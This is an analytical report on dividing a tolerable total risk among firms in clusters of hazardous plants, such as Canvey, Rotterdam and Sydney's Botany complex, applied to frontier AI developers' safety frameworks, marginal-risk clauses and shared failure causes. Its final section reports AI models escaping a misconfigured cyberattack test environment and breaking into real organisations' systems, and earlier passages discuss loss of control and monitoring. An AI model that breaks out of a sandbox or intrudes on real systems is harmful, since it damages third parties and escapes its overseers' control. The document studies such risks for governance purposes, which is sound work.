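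One argument for this rule is that a company that built a plant under a valid permit relied on that permit when it invested. Newcomers can also choose another site, and designing safety into a new plant is cheaper than adding it to an old one. But old plants are often in the worst condition, and the rule protects them from having to improve.

An existing firm may even have a reason not to reduce its risk, since any reduction makes room under the total for a competitor. That changes if newcomers can pay for the room. The gas terminal could cut its risk by 1 in a million for £1 million, and the chemical works would pay more than that to stay open.

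The regulator can enforce priority by refusing new permits, which is easier than reopening old ones. But it has to know how much risk each old permit allows, which may be more than the plant now imposes. If the refinery's permit allowed 8, the refinery and the gas terminal would together be entitled to 11, more than the tolerable total, before the third plant arrived.

### Cheapest reduction first

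The gas terminal can make the whole cut of 2.5 for £2.5 million, a tenth of the cost of the cap. The other four firms pay nothing, although the refinery then imposes twelve times as much risk as the terminal. Cheap measures are often still available at a plant because its owner has neglected them, so this split can be fairer than it looks. When that has happened, the rule makes the neglectful firm pay, whereas proportional cuts would punish the careful one.

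The regulator has to know what each firm's improvements would cost, and the firms have reason to exaggerate. If the gas terminal claimed that its cuts cost £3.5 million per unit of risk, the regulator would turn first to the tank farm. The tank farm would remove all 2 units of its risk for £6 million, the terminal would cut only 0.5, and the actual total cost would rise from £2.5 million to £6.5 million. The investigators at Canvey could judge for themselves what was practicable because they had inspected every installation.

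A regulator can keep the total cost low and spread it more fairly by separating who cuts from who pays. Suppose it gives each plant the proportional allowance in the table, then lets firms pay one another to cut. The gas terminal would make the whole cut of 2.5 in a million, 0.6 to meet its own duty and 1.9 on behalf of the others. At a price of £2 million for each one in a million, the others would pay the terminal £3.8 million instead of spending £7.6 million on their own cuts. The terminal would spend £2.5 million on the whole cut, leaving it £1.3 million better off.

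Such payments would work well if there were only one house. Suppose a second house, on the far side of the cluster, faces risks of 0.5 from the refinery, 0.5 from the gas terminal, 1 from the tank farm, 3 from the chemical works and 7 from the warehouse, 12 in all. If the gas terminal cuts its accident frequency by five sixths, the risk at the first house falls to the limit of 10, but the risk at the second falls only to 11.6. If every plant cuts its accident frequency by a fifth, the risk falls by a fifth everywhere, to 9.6 at the second house. A regulator that wants the cheapest solution therefore has to check that it meets the limit at every house, or at least at the worst-placed houses on each side of the cluster.

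### A boundary with no shares inside

The regulator can also set a limit on the total at the edge of the area and leave the firms to meet it together. If they bargain well, they will find the cheapest solution without the regulator needing to know their costs. But they may stall, each waiting for another to act, and if the total exceeds the limit, at 10.4 for example, the regulator cannot tell which firm is responsible.

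The rule therefore requires a body responsible for the whole area, such as the partnership that holds the Chemelot permit. That body decides whether a new firm may enter, and its members may be that firm's competitors.

Rotterdam's safety contours look similar but limit each company separately. If the house in the example stood just outside the contour, each plant could impose a risk of up to 1 in a million there, as under the cap. In practice the refinery could keep the risk allowance it already had, so the rule would come close to giving existing firms priority.

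### Measuring the total and limiting the plant in Sydney

An Australian authority calculated the total risk for a cluster of plants and then had to decide what to ask of each firm. In March 1980, after local councils and community groups had objected to the growing number of hazardous plants, the New South Wales Department of Environment and Planning began to investigate the combined risk from the Botany/Randwick industrial complex and neighbouring Port Botany, which covered about 600 hectares of Sydney. About 8,000 people lived within a kilometre of the complex.

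The department surveyed some 50 companies, drew risk contours for the main installations and combined them. Its criterion for homes was a risk of death of at most one in a million a year. It accepted higher risks where people spend less time: 5 in a million for shops, offices and sports grounds, 10 for quieter open space, 20 for public roads and 50 for industrial workers. It also limited the risk of injury. For example, heat that would burn a person within 30 seconds was not to reach homes more than 50 times in a million years.

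The department found 985 homes in what it called primary risk areas, where the risk was well above its criteria. About 2,000 people lived there, and their average risk of death was 8 in a million a year. That comes to one expected death about every 60 years.

| Installation | Homes in its primary risk area |
|---|---|
| Total oil refinery | 470 |
| ICI petrochemical complex | 260 |
| H.C. Sleigh fuel terminal | 202 |
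| A.C. Hatrick chemical works | 55 |
| Bayer pesticide plant | 47 |
| Amoco fuel terminal | 41 |

These figures add up to 1,075, which is 90 more than the department's total. The difference matches the 90 homes that the department found were exposed to the combined impact of ICI and H.C. Sleigh. A single company seems to have been responsible for most of the danger to each of the other 895 homes, about nine in ten. So although the area had some 50 companies, the hard question of how to divide responsibility arose mainly between two of them, over one group of streets.

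This may be why the department's recommendations resembled a cap on each source, although its study had emphasised the total. The companies on its list were to review their safety, install better controls and then show that the risk from their own plant was no more than one in a million at the nearest homes. Two plants that each just met this standard could together impose a risk of two in a million on a house between them, twice the criterion the department had used to judge the area.

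The department's position on new plants was also inconsistent. When discussing planning controls, it wanted to admit new hazardous processes only if they added nothing to the cumulative risk. Its formal recommendation required only that the risk from the new or enlarged plant as a whole meet the criteria. A new plant that added 0.9 in a million at a house already above the limit would fail the first test but pass the second. The department was firmer with the oil refinery, which could not expand unless it moved its liquefied gas storage to the site of a nearby power station.

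### Who pays when the plants stay

The department doubted that further controls would shrink the primary risk areas much, because its calculations already assumed good safety standards. The remaining options were to move the hazardous plants or the residents. The department thought closing or relocating the main plants was unrealistic, because the state government was promoting the complex and ICI had recently spent more than 500 million Australian dollars on expansion there. It did want to encourage Bayer, whose plant had no direct connection with the rest of the complex, to leave.

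For the rest, it recommended stopping the growth of housing near the plants and, if safety improvements proved insufficient, buying the homes still at high risk. It estimated the cost at about 30 million dollars, excluding the homes near the refinery, which were worth another 17 to 29 million. It also proposed a risk council that would seek powers to require the responsible companies to contribute to the purchases.

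Such contributions divide the cost of protecting people instead of the risk. When only one company endangers a house, it is easy to decide who should pay. For the 90 homes between ICI and H.C. Sleigh, the companies or the council would have had to choose among much the same rules as before: splitting the bill equally, splitting it in proportion to the risk, or charging all of it to whichever plant came later.

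The appendix *Statutory Planning Controls Applicable to the Study Area* shows how far the state could have enforced a total. Directions issued between 1977 and 1981 required the two local councils to refer applications for the port, the refinery zone and ICI's land to the department, and the minister decided them. One authority could therefore see most of the major proposals and refuse any that would take the area over a limit. But new houses in residential zones needed no planning consent, so the councils could not take industrial risk into account there, and the number of people living beside the plants was harder to control than the plants themselves.

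The firms also shared safeguards, and a limit on risk does not divide these among them. At Port Botany, the terminals depended on a single water main that delivered 120 litres a second for firefighting. The department calculated that each terminal's supply would last between half an hour and three hours if no other terminal was drawing on the main. Fires at two terminals at once would have left both with less. The department recommended doubling the supply before any more facilities opened at the port.

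### Newcomers and offsets

The IAEA's guidance starts with the whole area. Analysts should calculate the risk from each plant and from the area together, compare it with agreed criteria and identify the main contributors. In the short term, these contributors should reduce their risk wherever technically and economically feasible, and the authorities should allow no development that might increase the total.

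The refinery is the main contributor in the invented cluster. If it made the whole cut of 2.5, its risk would fall to 3.5 at a cost of £10 million, the same result as equal shares with the unused allowance passed on. This costs four times as much as having the gas terminal make the cut, but the regulator would not need to know what each firm's improvements would cost, and few residents would object to starting with the most dangerous plant. If the refinery could show that the cut was not economically feasible, the regulator would have to move on to the next plant on the list.

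For the longer term, the guidance allows a new or expanding industry into an area that has chosen industrial growth, but only if it can show at an early stage that the cumulative risk will not rise. Other activities may have to shrink to make room for it. If a sixth plant would add 0.5 in a million to the cluster's risk, one of its neighbours would first have to remove as much. The gas terminal could do this for £0.5 million. If the newcomer pays, it has a reason to choose a safer design, because it then has less risk to offset, whereas existing firms that have to pay have a reason to keep it out.

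The effect of an offset rule also depends on the total when it starts. Starting the rule before any cuts would leave the cluster's total at 12.5, which is above the limit. In an area with a total of 2, the rule would keep the total there, although the limit leaves room for another 8. An offset rule can therefore keep an area within the limit, but an area already above the limit also needs cuts.

The guidance also offers a way to choose between plans for a whole area. In one of its illustrations, authorities put each place in one of five classes for individual risk and do the same for noise, smells and pollution. A place with an individual risk above 10 in a million is in the worst class, and a single score in that class is enough to call for the removal of existing houses. The house in the example, at 12.5 in a million, would be in that class. Spending £2.5 million at the gas terminal to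 cut its risk to 10 in a million would take it out of the class and might save the cost of moving a family.

In another illustration, the authorities compare the present situation with three alternatives. If the area needs more housing, only one alternative remains. It cuts the area with a high individual risk from 10 to 5 square kilometres, costs eight times as much as the present arrangements and takes five years. The comparison gives the cost but not which firm pays. The area's steering committee decides that, and its action plan should state each measure, who is responsible for it, what it costs and when it has to be finished.

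## Do today's limits on frontier AI risk apply to one developer or to all of them?

Today's limits on frontier AI risk apply to one developer at a time, and often to one model at a time. Nobody has yet set a tolerable total risk for all developers combined that could be divided among them. Developers consider one another mostly when explaining why a rival's conduct might justify weakening their own safeguards.

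Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each system is built around a model, a program trained on large amounts of data that can write text and software or operate a computer. The disasters that developers plan for include a user making a biological weapon with a model's help, a large attack on computer networks, and a model acting against its developer's wishes. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring users and protecting the model from theft. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found conditions for halting a model's release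 in nine of them and for halting development in eight.

### What each developer assesses

At Seoul in 2024, developers committed to defining when severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable. Most of their frameworks assess risk at a similarly narrow level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to each "covered deployment", such as a new model, or an old one that OpenAI releases for download or gives significant new features. The company tests for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders then judges the remaining risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

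The assessment has no step at which OpenAI adds up the remaining risks from all its deployments. If five deployments each left a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm per year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 2,000 per year, but none of the five assessments would show it.

OpenAI has since widened its assessments, but its ratings still apply to single models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyberattacks to a model called Astra, which it announced in *Path to Astra*, and later gave one to GPT-6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'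 cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic uses a larger unit. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and the internal models that pose the greatest new risks. The report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Dutch rules similarly treated all of one company's tanks as a single establishment. But the policy gives no method for combining the risks from different models or kinds of disaster, and sets no numerical limit on the total.

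Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds for individual models. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Meta's February 2025 framework also applied to individual models, and its highest threshold depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

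| Developer | What it assesses | How other developers come into it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each covered deployment | Rival systems form part of the background risk and can justify weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic | All its deployed models, and some internal ones | Rival systems can help justify going ahead, if Anthropic explains the comparison |
| Google DeepMind | Each model | The company warns that its measures protect society only if others match them |
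| Meta, 2025 | Each model | A model counts for less if attackers could do the same without it |

### When a rival's system justifies weaker safeguards

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area, but only if the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also has to announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support the claim that they are.

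There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, such as a biologist whose harmless question a model refuses to answer. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusals inconvenience legitimate users just as much but prevent less harm. The British test of reasonable practicability would also require less of an operator whose safety device had become less useful.

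But under OpenAI's clause, another developer that adds risk can give OpenAI more room, whereas in a cluster of plants with a fixed total, a neighbour that adds risk leaves less room for everyone else.

OpenAI also does not quantify "meaningfully", so the clause could allow a series of small increases in risk. If five developers relaxed their safeguards in turn, and each raised the total risk by 4 per cent, the total would end up 22 per cent higher. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but it could still lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival's model later becomes safer.

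Anthropic's policy has no equivalent clause for lowering a particular safeguard, but it does allow the company to cite the risks from competitors' systems when justifying a decision to go ahead. This argument, called a marginal risk analysis, is that Anthropic's own risks are "relatively lower" given those that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

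This requires Anthropic to form some view of the industry's total risk, which the other policies do not clearly require of their developers. Anthropic also promises to admit when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk. But no level of total risk would oblige Anthropic to stop. The HSE took a similar position on the proposed refineries at Canvey.

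### Small additions to a large total

If chemical plants fail independently, the marginal risk of each plant is its own risk, whichever plants were there first. The risks from AI models can overlap, because an attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from a second.

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models. If only one were available, criminals would use it to cause an extra $9 billion of harm a year. With two available, the extra harm would be $12 billion, and with all three it would be $13 billion. These figures are invented, but if the models are close substitutes, each additional one would plausibly add less harm than the one before.

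A regulator could compare each model with a world that has no such AI. Each model would then add $9 billion, so all three would meet a limit of $10 billion per company, although the actual total is $13 billion. Adding the three figures would give $27 billion, which is far too high.

The regulator could instead ask how much harm each company adds to what its two rivals already cause. Each company could correctly answer $1 billion, because the total would still be $12 billion without its model. These answers add up to only $3 billion, so $10 billion of the harm is attributed to nobody. Each company can say that withdrawing alone would achieve little, even though the whole $13 billion would be avoided if all three withdrew.

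The result therefore depends on the baseline, the state of the world that a company compares its model against. Developers sometimes use a past baseline when deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a known biological threat more than the tools available in 2021 would. One of Anthropic's thresholds for new weapons suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. Under these tests, a rival's release in 2026 cannot make a model look harmless. It can still affect the later decision about which safeguards to require or whether to go ahead, because the marginal-risk clauses used at that stage take the present world as the baseline.

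### Steps that Anthropic leaves to the whole industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The third version took effect that month and separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

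Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused to build safeguards while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that the company no longer commits to pausing if it cannot put the required safeguards in place in time, but has not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

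The July 2026 version of the policy still lists what Anthropic would do itself alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. If AI could replace the rare experts who might design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its current protections to more uses of its models. It recommends that the industry go further and make it unlikely that even a well-funded team could steal a model or get round its safeguards. This would probably require Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND.

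The industry list becomes even harder to meet once AI could automate AI research. Under it, a developer should show that even its own chief executive could not use its systems to cause a catastrophe, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's own plans for this stage include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and an outside review of its Risk Reports.

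The industry list still does not limit the total risk from all developers. It is closer to setting the same cap for each one, because each item describes what "a frontier developer" should be able to argue about its own models, for example that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. It defines a highly capable model as one that can automate AI research. If it is close to building such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else is, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will match them, and delay until it can.

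Neither promise covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and one has poor safeguards. In that case Anthropic would rely on its own plans and judgement, although it says it would still strongly consider pausing. It thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

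Google DeepMind similarly says its own framework would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Both companies may be right and still find this convenient, since it gives each a reason to do less until the others act.

### Budgets inside a company and common thresholds between companies

Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI companies manage risk more like the nuclear power and aviation industries do. Their approach amounts to a risk budget for a single company. The company decides how much risk it will tolerate, then manages its models and safeguards to stay within that amount. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the whole company but have no figure to meet, and this approach would supply one.

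Suppose a company tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe and splits this among its models. To release another model, it would then have to cut the risk from the existing ones. But if six companies adopted the same budget and their accidents were independent, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,700 a year. The budget caps each company's total risk however many models it releases, but the public's risk still grows with the number of companies.

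*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and lists what remains unsettled. It finds that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often do not fit established risk management, and may even undermine it. In established practice, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it estimates the risk. A rule for combining risks would belong among these criteria, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets one out. Anthropic's subject-matter experts could judge two moderate risks acceptable together, and a reader would not know whether they had added the two or considered only the larger.

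Anterola and colleagues try to make the companies' thresholds comparable. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they propose measuring the extra harm expected from AI each year. For each type of attack, the analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. The analyst does this once with AI and once without, and the difference is the extra harm.

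For example, suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed one time in ten and cause $1 million of damage each time. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 per cent, the harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. A further factor adjusts for who has access. If releasing the model only to vetted customers causes a quarter of the added harm that public access would, the added harm falls to $20 million. Letting anyone download the model could raise it above $80 million, because users could then remove the safeguards.

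The method works better for some of the three risks the researchers consider than for others. For cyberattacks, a common standard looks feasible because OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, although the February version of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The numbers in the cyber calculation are the researchers' assumptions, which they want to replace with expert estimates and better data. For biological weapons, the evidence is too limited to support a figure. For automated AI research, the proposed standard is based on the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm, and it covers the wording used by all three companies.

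They want a common minimum that every company must meet and auditors can check, with each company free to be stricter. This could stop one company from gaining an advantage by choosing a vague threshold. But the same limit would still apply to each company separately. A common unit of harm would at least make it possible to estimate a total, provided the analyst allowed for overlap between similar models.

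It would be hard to check such a total against actual losses. One estimate the researchers use puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $10 billion caused by AI would be about 1% of the width of that range, so a regulator would have to rely on calculated risks, as the HSE did at Canvey.

### The laws and the White House accord

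California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars of damage. Unlike the British criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths, these laws set no maximum probability for a catastrophe. They require each large developer to manage and disclose the risks from its own models, but they do not limit the combined risk from several developers.

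Anterola and colleagues also point out that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. An AI model could therefore add billions of dollars a year to the cost of fraud through many small crimes without any one reaching the law's threshold. Harm spread across several companies' models would be just as hard to fit into the law's definition.

In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" means the large-scale effects that the most capable general-purpose models could have, not the combined risk from the whole industry. Each provider has to assess and reduce the systemic risks from its own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for its regulatory obligations, includes a step for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, so the company makes that decision first. One European office supervises all these providers and could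 in principle compare their assessments, but the Act sets no limit on their combined risk for it to enforce.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" and reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures apply to each company separately, so the accord sets no joint limit either.

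### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Proposals have since moved closer to joint rules. In September OpenAI asked for international standards to solve collective action problems, with agreed minimum levels for technical safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later made a proposal about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes two main ideas. Developers would share a limit on how far AI may exceed human capabilities, and this limit could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Each developer would also have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a capability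 threshold.

Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a system that faithfully follows human intentions if they could no longer understand it. Shared limits would also keep a careful company from losing business to a careless one. The first test would be whether people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian report on the same proposal, adds that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of the future, and that it wants other leading developers to accept the same principle.

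This cap would bind all the participating developers, unlike a safety framework that one company writes for itself, but it applies to each system and does not limit how many systems may reach it. Such a cap makes sense if the main danger is a single system that escapes control. If the danger is that many people misuse many systems, ten companies at the cap could impose more risk than two.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It measures ability, not risk, so adding up several models' scores would be meaningless. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

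The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It appeared a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented his own ideas for legislation on the pace of AI development. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a proposal to put a number on the developers' combined risk or to divide it among them.

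## Are frontier AI developers a comparable cluster?

Frontier AI developers resemble the companies at Canvey because several firms expose the same public to danger and nobody has to add up the total risk. The AI developers are harder to study because the Canvey investigators knew where every plant stood, what it held and roughly how often such equipment failed.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI developers and a group of neighbouring plants. The nearest works compare AI with one industry or one kind of product. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), a blog post, discusses the rules for pesticides and other chemicals. Under the European Union's REACH law, a company that makes or imports large amounts of a potentially hazardous substance has to register it. Registration covers a substance wherever it goes, so it suits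 software better than a limit at a factory fence, but registering substances one by one does not add up their risks.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for lessons in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer with a background in refining and chemicals applies probabilistic risk assessment to AI. MIRI studies the dangers of advanced AI.

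The six conditions in the table come from the Canvey and Dutch cases, and no published test for AI stands behind them.

| Condition | Canvey and the Dutch areas | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A known list of members | Seven companies at Canvey and Thurrock; Rijnmond had to compile an inventory | A handful of leading companies, but no official list |
| The same exposed people | Residents near the plants | Potentially everyone, though unevenly |
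| Events with estimated frequencies | Yes, with errors of up to tenfold or more | Rough figures for cyberattacks, little for anything else |
| Risks that can be added | Yes, with corrections for domino effects and common causes | Only after large corrections for overlap and common causes |
| One authority over all members | The HSE at Canvey; the province and municipality in Rotterdam | None worldwide |
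| Power to refuse or move a newcomer | Yes, through planning decisions and permits | No permits in the United States or the European Union |

### Who belongs and who is exposed

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI because it takes so much computing power, energy, money and expertise, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which leaves open whether this will last. Rotterdam's authorities had to deal with more than 180 hazardous companies, so there are not too many AI developers for a joint study.

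It is less clear where the list should end. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, but a developer that never wrote one could be just as dangerous. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management. xAI had published a draft framework by 2025, so it would be in the cluster if the test were publishing a framework, but not if it were Forum membership.

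Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. The regulated unit would then be much like the Dutch establishment, with all of a company's models counted together. A regulator could draw up a list of developers by size, but would have to revise it often because a new developer, unlike a new plant at Canvey Island, does not need a jetty or several years of visible construction.

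The people at risk are harder to define. American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a power station and to the population within 50 miles. For AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because the companies offer their services globally and an attack can reach any computer on the internet. All developers therefore expose the same public, but a map of risk contours would be useless because two neighbours could face very different risks if one of them depends on a hospital with badly protected computers.

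The limits used for chemical plants also give absurd answers for a population of 8 billion. Suppose that once in 1,000 years AI causes a catastrophe that kills one person in a thousand, or 8 million people. Each person's risk of being killed is then one in a million a year, which just meets the Dutch limit for a single site. Extending the British criterion of 2001 with a slope of minus one would allow a disaster of this size only once in 800 million years. The Dutch orientation value allows it once in 64 million billion years. Regulators did not draw these lines for such disasters, and their limits differ even for smaller ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries.

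### How often might it happen?

The Canvey team could extrapolate from smaller past accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a much thinner record for AI, so estimates rest mostly on risk models and expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues report that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Nobody holds all the relevant information either, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

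Cyberattacks are the most promising risk to quantify. Anterola and colleagues consider a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Under their illustrative assumptions, a company could keep the extra harm from such a model below $1 billion a year only by cutting attackers' access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year. That figure is proportional to the estimate of worldwide cybercrime, and the uncertainty in that estimate alone gives a range of about $13 billion to $133 billion.

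One of their sources is a test in which a model tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. More laboratory attempts would narrow that range, but they could not measure how often criminals would try such an attack or how well a real company would defend itself.

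Deliberate misuse is a deeper problem because attackers can choose which developer's model to use, whereas better protection at one plant does not make pipes corrode at another. If one company tightens its checks on customers, some attackers will move to another, so the frequency of misuse at each developer depends on the safeguards at all of them. Insurers have the same difficulty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that they will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, as they have with cyberattacks. It also predicts that AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but remain insurable, and regards larger ones as almost uninsurable.

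A study could still count smaller failures, as the Canvey team did. Irregular, which tests AI models for several developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models took harmful actions outside its test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer whose models went through 5,000 simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one such incident, and four such developers would have an 86 per cent chance between them. This calculation treats the runs as independent and holds only while the fault in the test environment exists. That fault was the same for every developer.

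### Adding the risks of seven developers

Some AI risks add up much as the risks from separate plants do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives the example of models that offer harmful health advice, where the number of accidents probably grows with the number of users. Two companies with 100 million users each, and no users in common, would cause about twice as many accidents as one. Misuse risks add up less simply, because similar models give malicious users overlapping capabilities.

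The harms also come in different units. Ziosi and colleagues list economic damage, deaths, loss of trust and violations of rights, and find little research on whether established ways of combining risks work for AI. Regulators have combined risks where the harm was the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts that the American authorities once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. They could do this because one authority licensed every launch.

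Even with a common unit, the total depends on whether the developers' accidents are connected. Suppose seven developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The figure is only for arithmetic, although a fictional example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the paper in which Campos and colleagues proposed a risk budget for each company, uses the same percentage for large economic damage. If the seven are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

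1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8 per cent a year

If all seven developers would fail together, the combined risk is 1 per cent. In an intermediate case, half of each developer's risk might come from a cause that affects all seven and half from its own faults.

| How the accidents are connected | At least one developer fails in a year | All seven fail in the same year | Expected number of failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
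| Independent | 6.8% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.07 |
| Half of each risk from a shared cause | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| All fail together | 1% | 1% | 0.07 |

The expected number of failures is the same whether the developers fail independently or together, as with the storm surge in the earlier example of three plants. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is about 50 per cent if they fail independently and just under 10 per cent if they fail together. Failing together could still be worse, because seven simultaneous failures might overwhelm the people who have to respond, and customers would gain nothing by switching developers.

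The regulator's best response also changes. If the developers are independent, closing one of them cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 6.8 to 5.9 per cent, and closing six cuts it to 1 per cent. If they would all fail together, the chance is 1 per cent however many of the six are closed, but removing the shared cause would remove the whole risk. Dividing a tolerable total risk among the firms does little good in that case, and a regulator would do better to work on whatever they have in common.

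### Four developers and one contractor

The incidents of 2026 show that developers share causes of failure. Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it. One test mistakenly gave the models internet access and used a name for the fictional target company that matched a real website. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google left the simulation and broke into the systems of real organisations. According to Semafor, at least OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure the models' raw ability.

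The public learned of this as a series of separate events. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular on 27 July and announced them on 30 July. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Google confirmed its own intrusions only in September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, they dated from May and affected three companies, and Google thought they did not warrant public disclosure because they caused the companies no harm.

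Anyone estimating accident rates from these announcements would have counted four developers failing independently, although one supplier's mistakes lay behind all four failures. Constantin concludes that the events are better evidence about the management of a supplier than about the models' abilities. But those abilities mattered too. Irregular says that the real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily break into it, and that the incident therefore reveals little about any one of them. The important point for a cluster is that models from four competing companies had much the same abilities and did much the same thing when the same barrier failed.

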